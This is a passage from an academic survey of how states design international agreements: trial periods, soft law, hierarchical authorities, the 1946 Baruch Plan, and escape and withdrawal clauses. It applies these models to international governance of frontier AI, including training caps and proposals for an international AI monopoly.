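and signs. The odds are the same, and so are the rival's gains if the treaty continues. The right to stop spares the state a loss of 16 half the time, so it is worth 8 before the cost of the decision. The state would sign as long as that cost stayed below 7.

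After bad news, renegotiating the treaty can be better than ending it. Suppose that in the later period the treaty produces a joint gain of 10 however things turn out. In the good case the state gets 6 and its partner gets 4, and in the bad case the state loses 16 and its partner gains 26. If they ended the treaty in the bad case, they would lose the joint gain. At renewal the partner can offer new terms, such as 5 for each. The partner would have preferred to keep the 26 under a permanent treaty, but the state would never have signed one.

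Learning may be harder than this, because a recession or a thaw between rivals can coincide with a treaty's first term, and members may blame or credit the treaty for effects it did not have. In Koremenos's model, such noise makes renegotiation less attractive. If the state in the example reads the evidence correctly only four times in five, it will sometimes renew a bad treaty or drop a good one. The expected value then falls from 6 to 3.8, slightly less than the 4 from a treaty that expired after one period. High bargaining costs also discourage renegotiation. Koremenos and colleagues report that commodity agreements among about forty countries come up for renegotiation much less often than monetary agreements among the seven G7 countries.

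The example also assumes that what a state learns stays true. A cap on AI training that proved harmless in its first term might do the state serious harm in its second, once the technology had changed. A government in that position would prefer repeated short terms to a single trial.

Koremenos tested the model on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which five states may keep nuclear weapons and the other members renounce them. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union proposed a treaty of unlimited duration. Italy, West Germany and other states objected to a permanent commitment whose effects on their security and civil nuclear industries they could not foresee. The final treaty, which took effect in 1970, provided for a conference 25 years later at which a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. In 1995 they extended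 it indefinitely, without a vote.

This history fits the learning model well, since hesitant states accepted a limited commitment and dropped the limit after 25 years of experience. But the majority decided whether to renew, whereas in the example each state decides for itself. A member that had fared badly under the treaty could have been outvoted and remained bound. To leave, it would have had to give three months' notice and state which extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests.

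Realists can also explain the outcome. The United States and its allies campaigned for a permanent treaty and got one. In return, states without nuclear weapons received political commitments on disarmament and a stronger review process, but they lost the leverage that another expiry date would have given them. The 25-year term is therefore better evidence that uncertainty made states cautious in the 1960s than that learning alone led them to make the treaty permanent in 1995.

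### Agreements that do not bind

States can also keep an agreement adjustable by not making it legally binding. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, use "soft law" to mean nonbinding rules that still shape what states expect of one another. SALT II, an arms control treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, is a borderline case. The United States never ratified it, and the Reagan administration ruled out doing so in 1982, but each side observed its limits for several years on condition that the other did.

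Guzman and Meyer offer four reasons for choosing soft law. The simplest applies when states only need a common standard and none would gain by departing from it. A nonbinding text is then enough and may be quicker to produce.

Their second reason is that punishment wastes value. When a state breaks a binding treaty, it loses reputation and may suffer retaliation, but its partners do not gain what it loses. Suppose a breach destroys 20 units of the parties' joint value, and punishment destroys another 30 under hard law but only 5 under soft law. If the chance of a breach is 15 per cent under soft law and 10 per cent under hard law, the expected loss is 3.75 under soft law and 5 under hard law, so the parties do better with soft law. If hard law cut the chance to 5 per cent, its expected loss would be 2.5, and they should make the treaty binding.

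Guzman and Meyer's delegation theory bears most directly on agreements that change. The name is a little misleading, because the power to change the rules goes to particular states and not to an international body. In this theory, some states break rules to cheat, hoping that others will go on complying. Others break a rule because they think it is out of date and want their partners to follow them to a new one. Soft law lowers the penalty for both. States should choose it when they expect the benefit of useful departures to exceed the harm from cheating and from self-serving attempts at change. This is most likely when nobody is sure that the current rule will suit future conditions and formal renegotiation would be slow.

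But few states can change a rule in this way. If a small country abandons a shared standard for testing AI models, the others can ignore its departure, but the standard may not survive if the United States or China abandons it. Soft law thus leaves every state formally free while giving the largest states most of the influence over how the rules develop.

The remaining reason concerns international tribunals, whose rulings bind at most the parties to a case but influence how every state interprets the underlying rule. Guzman and Meyer argue that governments that want more cooperation set up tribunals partly to draw in states that would refuse deeper commitments in a negotiation. A reluctant state can therefore face rising sovereignty costs from rulings that do not formally bind it.

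### The objection from power

Many institutions that would benefit states never come into being, so benefits alone cannot explain the ones that exist. Keohane argues that governments create a regime because they expect it to benefit them. This fixes the logic, but an analyst can still too easily look at an escape clause and think of a problem it might have solved. Koremenos and colleagues reply that they wrote their conjectures before the case studies began, and that some failed. None of the three studies that examined whether states restrict membership to deter cheating found support for the idea. The researchers then proposed other purposes for membership rules, such as reassuring outsiders, but acknowledged the danger of adjusting a model until it fits.

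Realists also object that institutions reflect the distribution of power more than the problems they are meant to solve. Keohane had allowed for much of this. In his theory states choose voluntarily, but powerful states may first restrict the choices open to the others. Every member can then be better off inside the regime than outside it, even if some are worse off than before the powerful states acted. Gruber's reluctant joiners are in this position. Keohane and Martin (1995) also criticised Mearsheimer's version of realism for not specifying when its generalisations apply.

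The Rational Design project gives power less attention. Koremenos and colleagues explain that formal theory offered no compelling results on power, and that leaving it out distorts their findings only if it is correlated with the variables they included. Power is probably not correlated with scientific uncertainty about the climate. But their variable for the number of states also covers inequality in states' capabilities, so it already includes power.

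The case studies suggest that power affects who gets what even where a functional problem explains the general form of an agreement. On the Rhine, the Netherlands lay downstream of a more powerful polluter, France, and had to pay for cleaner water. In the European Payments Union of 1950, the United States supplied the hard currency and secured majority voting on the managing board, while European governments kept a veto in the organisation above it. Power also varies with the issue. The United States tried to curb North Korea's weapons programme by rewarding the country with civilian nuclear reactors, because a country so isolated had little to fear from sanctions.

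The project studied only institutions that states had created, which is a more serious limit for anyone asking why states refuse agreements. Koremenos and colleagues acknowledge that this may bias the results. The project left out treaties that governments rejected, where sovereignty costs were most likely to have been decisive.

The political scientist Alexander Wendt, whom the editors invited to comment, also objected that the project treats uncertainty as a set of known outcomes with known odds, as the worked example does. If nobody can list the outcomes, a government cannot calculate what it might lose from a permanent commitment. It would still want a chance to reconsider, but it could not work out how long the first term should last or how much the right to renew is worth.

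Renewal can also weaken a state's bargaining position even if its rival has grown no stronger. Koremenos and colleagues note that a state can hold up a renegotiation to increase its share. A member that shared its research or closed a laboratory during the first term cannot easily undo those steps, so its partners may be able to impose terms at renewal that it would have refused at the start.

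## The case for hierarchical control

Flexible regimes deter violations because a state that breaks a rule can expect its partners to retaliate or stop cooperating later. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, point out that this threat may fail for a technology that can transform the balance of power, because a single violation could leave the violator too strong for anyone to retaliate. A right to withdraw raises a similar problem, since a state is most tempted to use it when it is close to a breakthrough, which is when the others most need it to stay. Advocates of hierarchical control conclude that some dangers call for an authority that can order a state to stop.

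### What command costs

David Lake's theory of hierarchy borrows from the economics of the firm. A car maker can buy parts from an independent supplier or take the supplier over. A contract is cheaper to run, but the supplier may raise its price once the car maker depends on it. After a takeover, the car maker can give orders but has another business to manage. In *Anarchy, hierarchy, and the variety of international relations*, Lake (1996) arranged security relations between states on a similar scale, from alliances to empires, according to who holds residual control. Allies each keep residual control over their own affairs, while in an empire the dominant state holds it for both.

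A state choosing a point on this scale faces two costs. The first is the expected cost of opportunism by its partner, which may desert it in a war, drag it into one or exploit its dependence. This cost falls as hierarchy rises, because the partner makes fewer decisions of its own. The second is the cost of governing the partner, which rises with hierarchy. The dominant state must buy or compel obedience, and may have to accept limits on its own power to reassure the partner. In Lake's model, developed at length in *Entangling Relations* (1999), states choose the arrangement with the lowest total cost.

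Some invented figures for a cap on AI training show how the choice can change.

| Arrangement | Chance of a violation | Cost of governing | Total if a violation costs 100 | Total if it costs 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty that any state may leave | 20% | 3 | 23 | 83 |
| Council with binding votes | 8% | 10 | 18 | 42 |
| Single authority that owns the facilities | 2% | 25 | 27 | 33 |

The council has the lowest total when a violation would do 100 units of damage, and the single authority has the lowest total when it would do 400, with the switch at 250. Advocates of hierarchical control in effect believe that violations involving the most dangerous technologies would do more than 250 units of damage. But if a great power's resistance tripled the cost of governing to 75, the authority's total would be 83 even in the last column, and the council would again be the better choice.

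Lake illustrated the model with the early Cold War, when the United States led an alliance in Western Europe and the Soviet Union ran something close to an informal empire in Eastern Europe. In *Escape from the State of Nature*, Lake (2007) then compared defence budgets across many countries and found that states in hierarchical relationships spend significantly less on defence, relative to their economies, than other states. Lake interprets this as states trading some sovereignty for protection. The finding fits this interpretation, but a state may also spend little because a stronger one would defend it even if it didn't take orders.

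In *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009), Lake put more weight on consent. A dominant state provides order, and in return subordinate states accept its commands as legitimate. This explains why a small state might follow a large one, but it is less useful for two rivals of similar strength, neither of which needs the other's protection. An authority over frontier AI would have to command two such rivals, the United States and China.

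### Binding alliances and borrowed sovereignty

Katja Weber reached a similar theory independently. Weber (1997), in *Hierarchy Amidst Anarchy*, argued that self-interested states voluntarily give up some sovereignty to obtain assurances from one another, and that they can choose how tightly to bind themselves. Weber's book of the same name (2000) argued that states choose the tightest arrangements only when they face both a serious external threat and a high risk that their allies will let them down. The German states and the Swiss cantons met both conditions in 1815 and formed confederations. When one condition was missing, states preferred looser alliances, as in the coalitions against Napoleon and later in NATO.

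A sudden threat could also revive stalled negotiations. The talks among the great powers, among the German states and among the Swiss cantons were all deadlocked until Napoleon escaped from Elba. In *Designing International Institutions*, a review of Weber's book, the political scientist Randall Stone found the history largely convincing but doubted that it tested the theory. Germany and Switzerland had centuries of confederation behind them, and Napoleon had already strengthened their central institutions, so they might have confederated anyway.

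Stone's other criticism matters more for an authority over AI. Weber attributed NATO's loose form partly to the United States facing less uncertainty than its allies. Stone replied that the real difference was in risk, because France had far more to lose if the United States abandoned it than the United States had to lose if France did. A firm in France's position could refuse the deal, but France could not opt out of European security. It took what the Americans offered, and they had no need to bind themselves further. The states that most want a binding authority therefore often have the least to offer in return.

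States can also hand over part of their sovereignty for a limited time. *Contracting States* (Cooley and Spruyt, 2009) treats sovereignty as a bundle of rights that states can divide and trade, often through "incomplete contracts" that leave some terms to be renegotiated later. Military bases are a good example. When Algeria became independent in 1962, France kept the use of a naval base there for fifteen years and of nuclear test sites in the Sahara for five. The United States obtained its Philippine bases for 99 years in 1947, and the two governments later shortened the term to end in 1991. The Philippine Senate rejected a new treaty that year, and the Americans left.

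A time limit makes hierarchical control easier to accept for much the same reason a trial period makes a treaty easier to sign. The host keeps residual control, so when the term ends it can take back the right it granted or ask for more in return. This works well for land, which the host recovers more or less intact, but not for shared research, which a state cannot take back.

### Ordinary rules and emergencies

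Leading states join organisations whose formal rules give weaker members more say than their strength would justify. Stone, in *Controlling Institutions* (2011), explains this as an exchange over time. A state that would do well outside an organisation cannot credibly promise to obey a rule that badly damages its interests, because everyone knows it could leave. Weaker states have worse alternatives, so others can believe their promises. The weaker members therefore get a generous share of formal control in ordinary times, and in return they let the leading state take over informally when it has a lot at stake.

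The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial crisis, is Stone's main case. The United States has only about 17 per cent of the votes, but the Fund has a weak executive board and a strong management that American officials can approach directly. In *The Scope of IMF Conditionality*, Stone looked for the effects of American influence in the Fund's own records of the policy conditions it attached to loans. That influence reduced the conditions, but only for important countries vulnerable enough to call on the United States for help, and in ordinary cases the Fund decided for itself.

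Two things limit how much the leading state can interfere. First, too much interference erodes an organisation's legitimacy, as happened to the IMF in much of the developing world, and weaker members will leave if the whole bargain becomes worse than staying out. Second, the organisation's design affects how difficult it is to interfere. Stone (2013), in *Informal governance in international organizations*, expects courts to be the hardest bodies to influence, because judges must justify their rulings in legal terms, and officials with broad discretion to be the easiest.

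Stone's theory explains how a powerful state can be persuaded to join, but it poses a problem for anyone who wants an authority that can command in a crisis. An AI authority would need executive discretion to act quickly, and this is the kind of power that a leading state can most easily influence. In an emergency, the authority could so restrain weaker members but probably not the leader. With two rival leaders, the exchange may break down because neither would let the other take control informally. Stone expects high levels of cooperation among several strong powers to require more transparent and legalised institutions, as in the European Union after 1986.

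### The Baruch Plan

The fullest attempt to put a military technology under international command came in 1946, and it had a precedent in aviation. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay that covers Waqar Zaidi's history of these efforts, describes interwar plans to put civil aviation under international control and create an international air force to keep the peace. By 1945 governments had settled for a promise in the UN Charter to make national forces available to the Security Council under special agreements, but they have never concluded one.

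Governments considered the idea again for atomic energy. In January 1946 the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission, made up of the Security Council's eleven members and Canada. A committee under Dean Acheson, then US under-secretary of state, asked a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal to propose an American position. The board's most influential member was the physicist Robert Oppenheimer.

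The consultants first considered inspection and unanimously concluded that it was not enough to provide security. They thought inspection would fail if rival states ran their own dangerous plants, and that disputes over which uses of nuclear science were acceptable could also make the system fail. Their report, published in March, proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium, including the mines, and run every dangerous plant itself. States could operate only safer facilities, under licence. An unauthorised plant would be a violation whatever its purpose, so nobody would have to judge its owner's intentions. The Authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that a state that seized those on its territory would alert everyone else and gain no decisive lead.

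President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the Commission, and Baruch did so on 14 June 1946. He kept the Authority and added penalties for violations. Offences would include possessing a bomb illegally, seizing one of the Authority's plants and obstructing the Authority's work. Permanent members of the Security Council would keep their veto but could not use it to protect a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock, but only after an adequate control system was working. The treaty would set out the stages of this transition.

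Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the reverse order. States would first sign a convention banning the production, possession and use of atomic weapons, and would destroy existing ones within three months of its taking effect. Each government would punish violations under its own law, and the Commission would work on control afterwards. Gromyko also insisted that the Security Council's veto stay as it was. In 1947 the Soviet Union offered periodic international inspection of declared plants, but it still refused international ownership, and under its proposal the inspecting body could only recommend action to the Security Council.

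On 30 December 1946 the Commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to adopt a report endorsing the main American proposals. The majority could not impose the plan, because the plan needed a treaty that the Soviet Union would sign, and the report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The talks continued without agreement, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb.

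Historians disagree about why the Baruch Plan failed. One explanation is that Stalin had already decided to build the bomb. He had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) gives little reason to think that any American offer would have stopped it. Another is that Baruch's additions were to blame. Acheson and Lilienthal thought the emphasis on punishment was a mistake, and Acheson reasoned that if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, whatever the voting rules.

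A third concerns the order of the steps. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and give up its programme while the United States still had bombs, and the Americans would have known how to make more even after disposing of them. The Soviet plan asked the Americans to disarm before anyone could verify that others had not armed. The historian Barton Bernstein concluded in 1974 that neither side was prepared to take the risks that the other required. Truman also felt less urgency than he should have because, as Emery-Xu and colleagues recall, he insisted that the Soviets would never develop a bomb.

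These explanations are compatible, but the veto probably explains least. The Soviet Union also objected to foreign ownership and to the order of disarmament, and its 1947 offer did not move far on either. Even without Baruch's penalties, it had good reason to fear the Authority, because a body that voted like the Commission would have outvoted it regularly, including on where to build power plants on Soviet soil. In Lake's terms, the danger was large enough to justify hierarchical control, but the cost of governing a resisting great power was larger. We cannot tell from this episode whether a milder American offer would have worked, because the United States never made one.

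### Proposals for AI

Emery-Xu and colleagues revived the consultants' argument when they compared four ways to govern AI with military uses. Under an option they call NPT+, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a few leading powers keep the technology, agree on how to use it and deny it to other states, which they compensate with access to its benefits. Verifiable Limits cap what anyone may develop. Either states or an international body would enforce the limits, and the body could, for example, block large training runs it had not approved. An International Monopoly puts the most advanced AI in the hands of one international organisation. The last option, hegemony, needs no agreement, because one actor gets so far ahead that nobody can catch up.

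Verifiable Limits have a poor record among great powers. Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology for which they had no substitute. The 1972 ban on biological weapons doesn't clearly qualify, because British analysts thought such weapons added almost nothing to a deterrent based on hydrogen bombs. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences once those defences began to look workable. Caps could also keep several competitors close to a breakthrough, which would give more of them a reason to cheat.

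A monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring, for the reason the consultants gave in 1946. If no state may own a large computing cluster, inspectors do not need to find out what each cluster is used for. The organisation would still have to control the supply of advanced chips and track where they went. Emery-Xu and colleagues caution that better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given result. A monopoly over the largest clusters might therefore have to extend to smaller ones every year, which would increase its sovereignty costs.

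They do not recommend one option for all circumstances. They consider NPT+ the most feasible because it has a precedent and leaves the leading powers' position intact. But it is enough only if the incentive to take risks weakens as the technology improves. If the leading powers keep racing, restricting the race to a few states only reduces the number of states that can cause a disaster.

An earlier proposal, outlined in 2023 by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, called for a monopoly from the start. Their Multinational AGI Consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human-level abilities. Its member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. The Consortium would be highly secure, focus on safety and share the benefits among its members. Companies could still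 develop narrower systems. The proposal deliberately did not address whether governments would accept the moratorium or how they would enforce it.

It dates from a brief period of enthusiasm for central institutions. That spring three founders of OpenAI had called for a superintelligence body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the UN Secretary-General had supported them. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reported that the search for a single institution had faded in less than a year. It expected a "regime complex" instead, a set of overlapping bodies with no authority over one another. The UN's Global Digital Compact of 2024 did not mention an AI agency, and *Silicon Sovereigns* found no political appetite for one.

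Later proposals have mostly divided the Consortium's functions or given its strongest members more control. *A Narrow Path* (2024), which Miotti co-wrote, proposes an international commission, a joint research laboratory and a tribunal. In 2025 the research group Forethought examined Intelsat, the satellite consortium founded in 1964, as a model for a joint AI project. Intelsat's members voted in proportion to their investment, which at first gave the United States more than half the votes. The members replaced Intelsat's interim rules with permanent ones in 1973. The draft agreement by Scher and others puts a US–China council at the centre.

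### Who controls the controller

An international monopoly on advanced AI would concentrate power in one organisation, perhaps irreversibly. Its staff could seize that power for themselves, or a group of states could capture the organisation and exclude the rest. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect developing countries in particular to distrust a body that richer states might dominate.

An AI organisation's lack of an army would be a weak safeguard. A scientific agency with a warhead would still need a missile to deliver it, but an advanced AI system could carry out cyberattacks or shape public opinion without such hardware. Emery-Xu and colleagues offer two better safeguards. Technical "keys" could prevent a training run from starting until every major power had consented. The organisation could also build its data centres where each major power could destroy them with conventional weapons.

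Both safeguards protect the strong much better than the weak, since a small state would have neither a key nor the missiles. The keys also bring back the veto, because any major power could stop the organisation from training a new system, even one that the others urgently needed for defence against a violator. This may be acceptable, since a veto over what the organisation builds is less damaging than the veto Baruch tried to remove. A state could withhold its key to delay a joint project, but not to escape punishment for a secret one.

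The more basic difficulty is getting the leading states to submit to control at all. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that governments will accept more control while they are unsure who would win a race, because each then has reason to limit the harm to the loser. The United States, by contrast, proposed the Baruch Plan when it already had the bomb and the Soviet Union did not. An agreement on AI would be easier to reach before either leading state pulls far ahead, and would become harder the longer one of them believes it has.

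A frightening event might also change governments' calculations, as Napoleon's return did in 1815. *Silicon Sovereigns* noted in January 2026 that AI had produced nothing as visceral as Hiroshima. But Hiroshima was recent in 1946, and governments still did not reach agreement. Fear increases the harm governments expect from a rival's opportunism as well as from the shared danger, so it can make them both want an authority more and refuse more firmly to trust one.

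If some powers still refused, the others could go ahead without them. Emery-Xu and colleagues imagine the United States and the European Union pooling their resources and gaining so large a lead that even other great powers could not catch up. Such a monopoly would not need its rivals' permission and might not need to inspect them much. China, however, would find it hard to distinguish from hegemony, and would have strong reason to race before the lead became permanent.

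## Do rights to leave or suspend obligations strengthen agreements?

Great powers rarely accept an authority that can give them orders, but they sign many treaties that they may leave. Functionalists think a right to leave or suspend obligations makes states willing to promise more, because a government can limit the damage if its promise turns out to be too burdensome. Sceptics reply that a promise is of little use to others if a state can drop it when it becomes inconvenient.

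The theory is most precise about escape clauses, which let a state suspend an obligation without leaving the agreement, but the best-known cases concern withdrawal.

### What an escape should cost

Almost all trade agreements contain some kind of escape clause. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner (2001) attribute this to governments' uncertainty about domestic politics. In their model, two governments face a repeated prisoner's dilemma over tariffs. Firms press for protection in every period, and nobody can predict how hard they will press next time. A government can keep its tariff low, raise it and accept a penalty agreed beforehand, or raise it and refuse the penalty. If it refuses, the other government never cooperates again.

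Suppose the pressure on a government to break its promise, measured by what it would gain that year, is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 10. If suspending its obligation carries a penalty of 6, the government complies whenever the pressure is below 6, which is 60 per cent of the time. In other years it accepts the penalty, suspends its obligation and then returns. Suppose also that it would leave for good rather than accept a penalty above 8 to stay in.

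| Price of escape | Years it complies | Years it suspends | Chance of leaving in any year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 80% | 0 |
| 6 | 60% | 40% | 0 |
| 9 | 80% | 0 | 20% |

At a price of 2, the agreement survives but restrains the government in only one year out of five. At 9, the government complies more often while it remains a member, but it leaves as soon as the pressure exceeds 8, so it has only about an 11 per cent chance of still being a member after ten years. Negotiators don't know exactly how much pressure would make a government leave, so they have good reason to set the price somewhat below their best guess of that level.

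More compliance is not always better, either. Suppose a suspension leaves the partner worse off by 5. In a year when the pressure is 7, the government can suspend its obligation, pay the partner 6 and leave both of them better off by 1. If the price of suspending were 8, the government would comply and neither would gain. Both gain only if the partner receives the payment, which is unusual between states. Guzman (2003) points out in *The Design of International Agreements* that someone who breaks an ordinary contract pays damages to the other party, but states almost never provide for damages in their treaties.

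The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization (WTO), came closer to requiring real compensation. A country that used its escape clause had to negotiate compensation with the exporters it hurt, such as by lowering another tariff, or face equivalent retaliation. Nobody had to collect this compensation by force. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, a state compensates the others because doing so shows that it intends to return to compliance, and the institution only has to tell the other members whether it has done so.

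The model predicts that governments will use escapes with lighter penalties more often. Anti-dumping duties, which a country may impose on imports sold at less than fair value, carry a lighter penalty than safeguards because they require no compensation. Rosendorff and Milner report 92 American cases under safeguard law from 1975 to 1990, about six a year, and 77 anti-dumping petitions from 1994 to 1999, about thirteen a year. This fits the prediction, but the comparison is rough because the periods and legal tests differ.

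The model also assumes that political pressure on governments does not depend on the rules. *Endogenous Politics and the Design of Trade Institutions* drops this assumption and finds that models which keep it miss important effects of escape clauses. Firms may well lobby harder if they know that the government can lawfully protect them. If this raised the lowest pressure in the example from 0 to 3, the government would comply only 43 per cent of the time at a price of 6.

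Escape clauses suit tariffs because a government can lower a tariff again after raising it. A government that suspended a cap on AI training for a year could return to the cap and still keep the model it had trained during the suspension. No agreed payment would remove that advantage. Rosendorff and Milner note that the SALT agreements on nuclear weapons had no escape clause. This may be partly because an advantage gained during a suspension would also have been hard to reverse.

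### Why good compliance may mean little

The sceptical case draws heavily on *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996). Downs and his colleagues were answering scholars they called the managerial school, who had found that states mostly comply with treaties even when nobody enforces them. These scholars blamed most violations on unclear rules, lack of capacity or unexpected economic and social change, and recommended help and consultation over punishment.

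Downs and colleagues thought the evidence misleading because states choose which treaties to make. They compared states to a school orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals but may still make few mistakes, perhaps only because it has switched to easier music. Likewise, governments that can't enforce a demanding treaty may sign an undemanding one and comply with it almost perfectly.

In one example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. If one breaks an agreement to cut them, the other raises its own tariffs as punishment. Two periods of punishment are enough to protect a 5 per cent cut. But as the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefits of the treaty, and even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than 37.19 per cent. The exact figure depends on how much the countries value the future, but the general result is that deeper agreements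 need stronger enforcement.

Several of their historical examples fit the theory. SALT II would have allowed the superpowers' nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 per cent. When governments agreed to deeper trade commitments in the Uruguay Round, they also made retaliation for violations close to automatic, although GATT members had used sanctions only once before. START is harder for the theory to explain, because it cut strategic warheads by about 40 per cent without provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that these cuts may be less deep than they look, because the baseline was the behaviour of a Soviet system that had disappeared.

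Downs and colleagues don't examine exit clauses, but a sceptic could extend their argument: if a state can leave without losing much, its partners can hold it only to what it was nearly willing to do anyway. This extension is weaker than it sounds, because an exit clause removes only the additional consequences of acting illegally. A state that leaves lawfully still suffers a permanent end to cooperation, which is the harshest punishment in the tariff example.

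How much a right to leave matters depends on whether the remaining members can deny the agreement's benefits to a state that leaves. In trade they can, by raising their own tariffs. In climate policy they mostly can't, because a state that leaves still benefits from everyone else's emissions cuts. In arms control they can drop their own limits, but this may not help much if the state that left already has a lead.

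Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, observes that states must settle the terms of an agreement before they can enforce it. If they expect to deal with one another for a long time, the threat of future retaliation makes enforcement easier, but each state also has more reason to hold out for better terms because it will be bound by them for longer.

For example, suppose two governments disagree over a clause worth 1 a year to the winner, and each would lose 3 by holding out. In a two-year agreement, the clause is worth at most 2, so neither holds out. In a twenty-year agreement, it is worth 20, so a government would hold out even with a one-in-five chance of winning. A right to suspend or leave lowers the stakes because it makes the first bargain less final. Rosendorff and Milner drew on Fearon's work for this argument, and argued that some trade agreements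 would have been politically impossible without escape clauses.

A withdrawal clause can cause bargaining problems later, however, because it lets states lawfully threaten to leave unless they get better terms. The threat is most useful to the state whose departure would most harm the others.

### Evidence from large samples

States clearly like to have a way out of their agreements. Barbara Koremenos, who led the Rational Design project, later assembled a random sample of 234 agreements registered with the United Nations. In *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (2016), she reports that 70 per cent of them allow withdrawal and 19 per cent have an escape clause. Only 13 agreements, about 6 per cent, have no withdrawal clause, escape clause or time limit.

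The details of these rights suggest that negotiators try to stop states from abusing them. Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, studied 86 agreements and found longer notice periods where states had more incentive to cheat. Helfer (2019), in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*, reports that Koremenos's larger study found the same pattern. That study also found longer waiting periods, during which a new treaty's members cannot give notice, where governments had trouble sticking to their own plans. These findings don't show that the designs work.

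The best test of whether letting governments suspend obligations leads them to make deeper commitments comes from trade. In *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?* (2008), Jeffrey Kucik and Eric Reinhardt compared countries with and without a domestic anti-dumping system, which a government needs before it can use the WTO's anti-dumping rules. Countries with such a system were more likely to join the WTO, accepted tighter limits on their tariffs and charged lower tariffs in practice. The study's statistical methods allowed for the possibility that countries adopted anti-dumping laws because they planned to join. In *The Politics of Trade Agreement Design* (2015), Baccini, Dür and Elsig found that deeper preferential trade agreements also tend to be more flexible.

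The lower tariffs are particularly important because tight limits on paper could mean little if governments regularly escaped from them. These governments also traded more freely in practice. But the result concerns a right to suspend obligations in a field where partners can retaliate, so it doesn't show that a right to leave an arms treaty would have the same effect.

The evidence from environmental treaties is less consistent. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) codes the withdrawal notice periods in 619 treaties and models which treaties states joined. About 34 per cent of the treaties required exactly twelve months' notice, just over a quarter required less, and only about 2 per cent required more. The other 36 per cent specified no notice period.

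Between 2004 and 2014, the odds that a state would sign a treaty were over ten times higher if it required more than a year's notice of withdrawal than if it required exactly a year, and about one-sixth as high if it required less. This would make sense if governments worry more about their partners leaving suddenly than about being unable to leave quickly themselves. But so few treaties require more than a year that a handful could account for the result, and between 1994 and 2004 long notice had the opposite effect. The study gives better support to flexibility within a treaty, such as reservations and opt-outs. Each additional point on a flexibility scale from 0 to 3 roughly doubled the odds of signature, while provisions for sanctions lowered them sharply.

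Peacock and colleagues also found that governments favour notice periods they already know. The odds of signing a treaty were about twice as high for a state that had signed four earlier treaties with the same period as for a state that had signed one. They attribute this to officials who work on many treaties and come to like familiar clauses, or want to show that their earlier advice was sound. If so, an exit clause may be popular partly because of habit rather than careful judgement about risk.

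States use their exit rights, but not often. In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), a study of a practice that lawyers and political scientists had largely ignored, Laurence Helfer counted roughly 1,500 withdrawals from about 5,400 multilateral agreements since 1945, a small number given how many members those agreements had. In *Hello, Goodbye* (2019), Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas studied 493 international organisations and found about 200 withdrawals since 1945. States were more likely to leave when their preferences had diverged from those of other members or when others had already left, and nationalism was not the main driver.

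The low rate of withdrawal could mean that exit rights do little harm, or that most agreements require too little of states to be worth leaving. A review by Hoffman and colleagues (2022), *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, gives some support to the second explanation. It covered 224 studies and combined the results of the 82 higher-quality ones. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. In other fields, enforcement was the only design choice that showed potential to make treaties more effective, as Downs and colleagues would have predicted.

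A treaty's text does not fully show how it is enforced, though. In *What's Left Out and Why?*, Koremenos (2012) found punishment provisions in 46 per cent of the sampled economic agreements but only 17 per cent of those on security. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has none, despite the large incentives to violate it. Koremenos argues that states sometimes leave punishment out on purpose, on the implicit understanding that it remains possible.

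### What the samples leave out

Like the Rational Design studies, these samples exclude treaties that governments refused to sign. Suppose governments would sign ten demanding treaties with exit rights and later abandon four, but would sign only two without exit rights and keep both. Among signed treaties, the failure rate would be 40 per cent with exit rights and zero without, even though exit rights would leave six demanding treaties in force rather than two.

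The bias could also run in the other direction. If negotiators grant exit rights mainly when they expect little conflict, those treaties will last for reasons unrelated to the clause. And if negotiators add flexibility because a treaty is deep, as they may in trade, a correlation between flexibility and depth doesn't show that flexibility made depth possible. Kucik and Reinhardt deal with these problems better than most researchers, but their evidence covers only one mechanism in one regime.

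Broad agreement at the start is also a poor guide to how long a treaty will last. *The Breakdown of International Treaties* (2025) argues that treaties negotiated amid intense disagreement have often proved durable, while many adopted by overwhelming consensus have been fragile. One possible reason is that governments that have fought over the terms already know which ones they can accept. If so, some of the hard bargaining that Fearon described may be worthwhile, and a clause that lets negotiators postpone their disagreements may cause problems later.

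### Exits from arms treaties

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 strictly limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. It had no end date, but either side could leave with six months' notice by citing a threat to its supreme interests, the same ground as in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States gave notice in December 2001 and left in June 2002. Russia then declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a nuclear arms treaty that had never entered into force.

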